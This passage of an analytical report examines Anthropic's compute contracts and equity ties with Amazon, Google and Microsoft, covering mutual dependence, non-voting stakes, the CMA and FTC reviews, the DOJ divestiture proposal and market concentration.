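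How tightly the contracts tie Anthropic to its backers depends on its growth. In the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs were $9.9 billion, or about $39 billion a year. The average annual minimums for Google, Amazon and Microsoft add up to about $34 billion, nearly nine-tenths of that. If Anthropic's computing needs doubled, the same minimums would cover less than half of them. If its needs fell by a third, it would be paying for capacity it didn't use, and having three suppliers wouldn't help because it would owe money to all of them. InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude* similarly concludes that having several suppliers gives Anthropic real options but leaves it with a fixed bill that its revenue has to exceed.

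Having several suppliers protects a buyer if one of them performs badly, but does little to help if the buyer itself has a bad year. The SpaceX contract is the exception, because Anthropic can leave it on short notice. But SpaceX can cancel too, and it develops models that compete with Claude. This flexibility may be risky for a company that can't easily replace the computers.

Anthropic has also reduced its reliance on Amazon and Google partly by making the same kind of deal with others. Microsoft, like Amazon and Google, is now an investor, supplier, marketplace and competitor.

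### Amazon's dependence on Anthropic

Amazon would also lose a great deal if Anthropic left. By Sean's calculation, Anthropic's minimum commitment is about 19% of the roughly $578 billion in contracted sales that AWS had yet to deliver at the end of September 2026. Amazon also needs Anthropic as the leading customer for Trainium. Designing a chip costs much the same whether Amazon uses a thousand or a million, so a very large user makes the program more worthwhile. Anthropic's use of Trainium also shows other developers that the chip can handle advanced models. In a document that FTC staff read, an unnamed cloud provider wrote that its partner's brand had attracted other customers.

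A cloud provider can rent unused computers to someone else, but that is probably harder with Trainium than with Nvidia's chips, because fewer developers have written software for Trainium. Several large data centers built for Anthropic would be hard to fill quickly. Google is less exposed, since it also uses TPUs to train and run its own Gemini models.

Anthropic still depends more on Amazon than Amazon does on Anthropic. The minimum Anthropic must pay Amazon averages about 16% of Anthropic's revenue at the third-quarter pace, but only 1.5% of Amazon's. If the two companies fell out, Amazon would have a costly problem in one division, while Anthropic might be unable to serve some of its customers. Anthropic had the most bargaining power before it signed the ten-year contract, because Amazon needed a leading Trainium customer. Amazon is now entitled to at least $110 billion even if Anthropic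 takes its work elsewhere. But that right is worth little if Anthropic runs out of money, so Amazon still has a strong reason to keep Anthropic solvent.

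## Whether the stakes give Amazon and Google control

Critics mean different things by "control". Some mean voting power, which lets shareholders choose directors and block decisions. Others mean the influence a company can have over a partner that needs its computers or money. Still others mean that a few companies dominate the AI market, whether or not any of them can tell Anthropic what to do. An investor without votes can still have plenty of influence, so each claim needs its own evidence.

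### Votes

Amazon and Google own more than a quarter of Anthropic, but only in non-voting shares. When the stock began trading on November 19, 2026, Amazon held 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, according to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Google's stake includes about $10 billion of stock it bought at the offering price in a private sale. Lichtenberg puts the two companies' total investment at roughly $51 billion, well above the $32 billion total from earlier public figures.

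The founders have most of the votes on general matters. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single special share that carries 50.1% of those votes and is held by a company that the seven co-founders organized. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic, elects a majority of the board. If Amazon and Google sold all their shares to outsiders, the shares would generally gain votes, but the buyers still couldn't outvote the founders.

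The contracts also limit how much of Anthropic the two companies can own. Amazon can convert its remaining notes into shares only while its stake is at or below 12%. This cap applies only to conversion, so Amazon can own 14.6%. Amazon could have waived the cap for the stock market listing but chose not to. If all its notes converted, it would own 23.6%. Google's limit is about 15%, according to court documents cited by Fortune.

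The cap on Amazon's stake gives Anthropic little protection because Amazon can lift it. Amazon's lack of voting rights protects Anthropic much better, since even a 23.6% stake would not let Amazon elect a director.

Non-voting shares also affect what Anthropic has to disclose. US securities rules require a company to describe its large transactions with related parties, such as directors, executives and anyone who owns more than 5% of a class of voting shares. Critics object that a definition based on votes leaves Amazon and Google, two of Anthropic's largest suppliers, out of the related-party section. Investors can still find the minimum payments and a warning about conflicts of interest elsewhere in the prospectus, but not the single account of each company's dealings with Anthropic that would be required if that company held, say, 6% of the voting shares.

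### Influence without votes

British merger law is useful here because it covers influence that doesn't come from votes. When the CMA reviewed the two partnerships in 2024, it had to establish three things before it could examine their effect on competition:

1. The two businesses had ceased to be distinct, meaning that they had come under common ownership or control. The lowest level of control, "material influence", was enough.
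2. The deal was large enough. Either the target's UK turnover exceeded £70 million, or the two businesses together supplied at least 25% of some type of good or service in the UK.
3. If the companies had already completed the deal, no more than four months had passed since then, or since the CMA learned the important facts, whichever was later.

Material influence means being able to affect how a company runs its business, including its strategy and commercial goals. An investor might get it from votes, board seats or supplying something essential. A lender can have it if it could threaten to withdraw its loans unless the company follows a particular policy.

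The CMA decided the Amazon case on September 27, 2024. Amazon had the right to consult with Anthropic's managers, advise them on significant business issues, and raise concerns about those issues. The CMA thought that these rights, and the agreements to supply computing and sell Claude, could in principle contribute to material influence. Amazon consistently maintained that it had not gained such influence.

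But the CMA never decided whether they did, because the deal was too small for it to review. Anthropic's UK turnover was not above £70 million. The CMA tried several ways of defining what Amazon and Anthropic supplied, and asked them and third parties for data, but found no definition that brought their combined share to 25%. The decision covers only Amazon's first $4 billion of investment.

The CMA learned of Google's rights in April 2024, while it was looking into Amazon. Unlike in the Amazon case, it examined how much influence Google had over Anthropic. It announced its decision on November 19, finding that Google had too little influence to count as material.

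Google had non-voting shares and no right to a seat on Anthropic's board. As far as Anthropic knew, none of the trust's members had ever worked at Google. A side agreement, last revised in August 2024, let Google consult with and advise Anthropic's managers on significant business issues. The CMA accepted that such rights could help an investor influence a company, but other investors had the same or similar rights, and their interests might differ from Google's.

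That last point is only partly reassuring. Amazon also had consultation rights. Like Google, it sells computing to Anthropic and develops competing models, so the two would probably give the same advice on some questions, such as whether Anthropic should build its own data centers.

The CMA then considered Google's role as a supplier of computing, a sales channel and a source of money. Anthropic seemed to have arranged its business to avoid depending on one supplier. It used Amazon as its primary cloud provider in 2023, sold Claude through several channels, and kept raising money from a range of investors. None of the agreements required Anthropic to get Google's consent before acting.

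The best evidence came from the companies' internal documents. The CMA read many of them and found a lot of contact between Google and Anthropic, but most of it was technical and concerned the computing and sales agreements. It found no sign that Anthropic deferred to Google's interests in its commercial decisions. These documents are more convincing than the companies' public statements because they were not written for a regulator, but they stop in 2024, before Anthropic signed the much larger contracts of 2026.

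### Why "cleared" is the wrong word

The CMA's *Alphabet Inc. (Google LLC) / Anthropic merger inquiry* (2024), its case page for the Google review, states that the partnership "does not qualify for investigation" under the merger rules. The CMA reached the same conclusion about Amazon's partnership. It therefore never judged whether either deal harmed competition, and it had no reason to consider whether the deals inflated cloud revenue.

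The only finding on influence concerns Google, which was probably in a weaker position to influence Anthropic than Amazon was. Amazon was Anthropic's primary cloud provider and was working with it on future chips. The CMA left open whether Amazon had material influence in 2024.

Anthropic would now be much less likely to fall below the size threshold for a UK review. The UK raised the turnover threshold to £100 million in January 2025, but at its revenue pace in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic would exceed that if Britain accounted for just 0.2% of its sales. A new review would still require a new deal or a change to the old one, because of the four-month limit. The CMA left room for this by confining its Google decision to the partnership "in its current form". As of January 2026, its case page listed nothing after the publication of the full decision in December 2024.

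### What the investors learn about Anthropic

In the United States, FTC staff examined influence without having to decide whether a merger had occurred. They found that at least one partnership let the cloud provider's executives consult with or advise the developer, and at least one gave the provider advance notice of important decisions. The staff did not name the companies in these passages, but the CMA's decisions confirm that both Amazon and Google have consultation rights. It is still unclear which providers get advance notice.

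The staff found that these rights varied in how much the providers had used them and in how much they could affect the developer's daily work. The staff's evidence on providers' access to information is more detailed. At least one provider could see its partner's customer numbers and data on the partner's direct sales outside the provider's cloud. In one case, a provider also saw weekly revenue trends. At least one contract required the developer to share financial and performance data.

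Some providers wanted this information for their own AI models. One called its partnership a "bridge" that would help it learn to build advanced models. At least one had access to the text its partner's models produced and planned to train its own models on that text. A provider also noted that its partner "continues to feel competitive threat" from it. These documents are also anonymized, so they show what such partnerships make possible rather than what Amazon or Google did.

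Knowing a competitor's business can be valuable even without control over it. Suppose Amazon sees that banks are switching from an expensive version of Claude to a cheaper one. It could design and price one of its own Nova models for those banks before Anthropic had published anything about the trend. Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that its cloud providers may learn things about its operations that help them compete with it, and that they may give computing capacity to rivals "in which they have invested".

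Some of this information comes from running a cloud marketplace rather than from the investments. The company that runs the marketplace can see how often its customers use each model, whether or not it owns shares in the developer. Amazon would therefore still know a good deal about Claude's sales if it sold its whole stake.

The staff listed this access to information as an "area to watch", along with switching costs and access to computing and talent. Two Republican commissioners objected to that part of the report. Ferguson voted to publish the report, but in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025) he called the section speculation. He argued that a quick study of three partnerships could not support broad conclusions, and told readers to skip the section or read it "with tremendous skepticism".

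Holyoak (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, agreed with him about the section but thought the report left no doubt that the three cloud providers play significant roles in shaping AI. She suggested future work might look at whether agreements between these companies contain terms that restrict free speech.

Ferguson is right that the section doesn't prove harm. The staff had acknowledged this themselves, noting that measuring the effect on competition would have required evidence from other companies in the market. But his objection doesn't apply to the earlier part of the report, which describes what the contracts and documents contained. Ferguson also wrote that the FTC should make sure large technology companies don't control AI innovators in order to weaken them as competitors.

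Ferguson became the FTC's chairman three days after publishing his statement. In October 2026 the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, but *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) describes an investigation into AI safety, a separate issue from who owns Anthropic's shares.

### The attempt to make Google sell

The US Justice Department came closest to breaking up one of the partnerships, in a case about Google's dominance of internet search. In August 2024 a federal judge, Amit Mehta, ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in that market. That November the department proposed remedies, one of which would have made Google sell its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic. The department reasoned that AI products might become competitors to Google's search engine, and that Google should not own stakes in potential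 competitors.

Anthropic objected, telling the court in February 2025 that losing Google's investment would give an advantage to OpenAI and its partner Microsoft. The department dropped the forced sale in March, citing a risk of unintended consequences for AI, and asked instead that Google give notice before making future AI investments. In his September 2025 remedies decision, Mehta restricted Google's exclusive distribution deals and ordered it to share some search data with competitors, but Google kept its stake in Anthropic.

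This episode is weak evidence for either side. The department never showed that Google controlled Anthropic, but its reason for withdrawing the proposal wasn't a finding that Google lacked control. It seems to have concluded that a forced sale could hurt Anthropic, even though the sale was meant to make the company more independent.

### Concentration of the market

The claim about concentration doesn't depend on Amazon or Google influencing Anthropic's decisions. Lichtenberg reports that Lina Khan, who opened the FTC study as the agency's chair, told Axios in November 2026 that the stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators. In a 2023 newspaper article that the FTC staff quote, she warned that companies controlling essential inputs such as computing could use them to shut out or discriminate against rivals.

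Some evidence suggests that smaller developers struggled to get computing power. One cloud provider wrote in an internal document that a few large customers were using a disproportionate share of its scarce chips. In 2023 a provider wrote that it couldn't serve a growing number of startups, which needed chips for short periods and couldn't commit to long contracts. FTC staff worried that owning part of one developer might give a provider another reason to withhold computing power from the others.

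The shortage alone does not prove that. A provider short of chips will usually favor a customer with a huge contract, whether or not it owns part of that customer. The investments probably contributed indirectly, by giving Anthropic the money to become such a large customer.

Part-ownership can also make companies compete less hard with each other, even if the shares carry no votes and the shareholder has no influence over the other company. Suppose Google's Gemini wins a contract that would have brought Anthropic $100 million in profit, and Google earns the same profit on it. Google owns 13.4% of Anthropic, so it indirectly bears $13.4 million of Anthropic's loss and is only $86.6 million better off. It would have gained the full $100 million if it had taken the contract from a company it didn't own shares in.

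The effect in this example is modest, and Google has many other reasons to want Gemini to succeed. But the FTC staff found one document that fits the theory. Executives at a cloud provider agreed in a meeting that "double-spend[ing]" on generative AI made little sense when the company had already invested in a developer. If the investment led that provider to spend less on its own models, customers may have ended up with one fewer competitor to choose from. This is a better argument for concern about the stakes than the claim that Amazon or Google runs Anthropic. The UK test would not cover this effect if the investor had no material influence.

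On the other hand, the money helped Anthropic become a strong competitor to OpenAI and to Google itself. Without it, Anthropic might have been weaker, rather than equally strong and more independent. Critics who compare today's market with one in which Anthropic had the same computers but different owners assume that somebody else would have paid for those computers.

Supporters of intervention also worry about what would happen if the arrangement failed. In the Roosevelt Institute's *Policy Experts Discuss Anthropic and the Generative-AI Economy’s Financing Web* (2026), three experts discuss the risks for workers and retirement savings, including for people who own no AI stocks. These risks are a good reason for regulators to watch the finances of all three companies, but they would be just as good a reason if Amazon and Google had lent Anthropic the money and owned no stake in the company.

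The companies deny that the investments compromise Anthropic's independence. Anthropic told the CMA that it doesn't base its commercial strategy on how its investors' businesses might be affected. Google said publicly in 2024 that Anthropic was free to use several cloud providers and that Google did not demand exclusive rights to Anthropic's technology. Google's claim matches the terms that the CMA read, and the CMA's search of internal documents supports Anthropic's claim, at least regarding Google. No regulator has published a comparable finding about Amazon's denial.

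These replies concern influence and leave the problem of information largely unanswered. Forcing Amazon and Google to sell their stakes wouldn't solve it either, because they would still run the marketplaces through which Anthropic makes nearly half its sales. A narrower rule might work better, such as barring the teams that develop Nova and Gemini from seeing Anthropic's confidential data. That would let Anthropic keep its investors and its computers, although an outside regulator would have to check that the teams complied.
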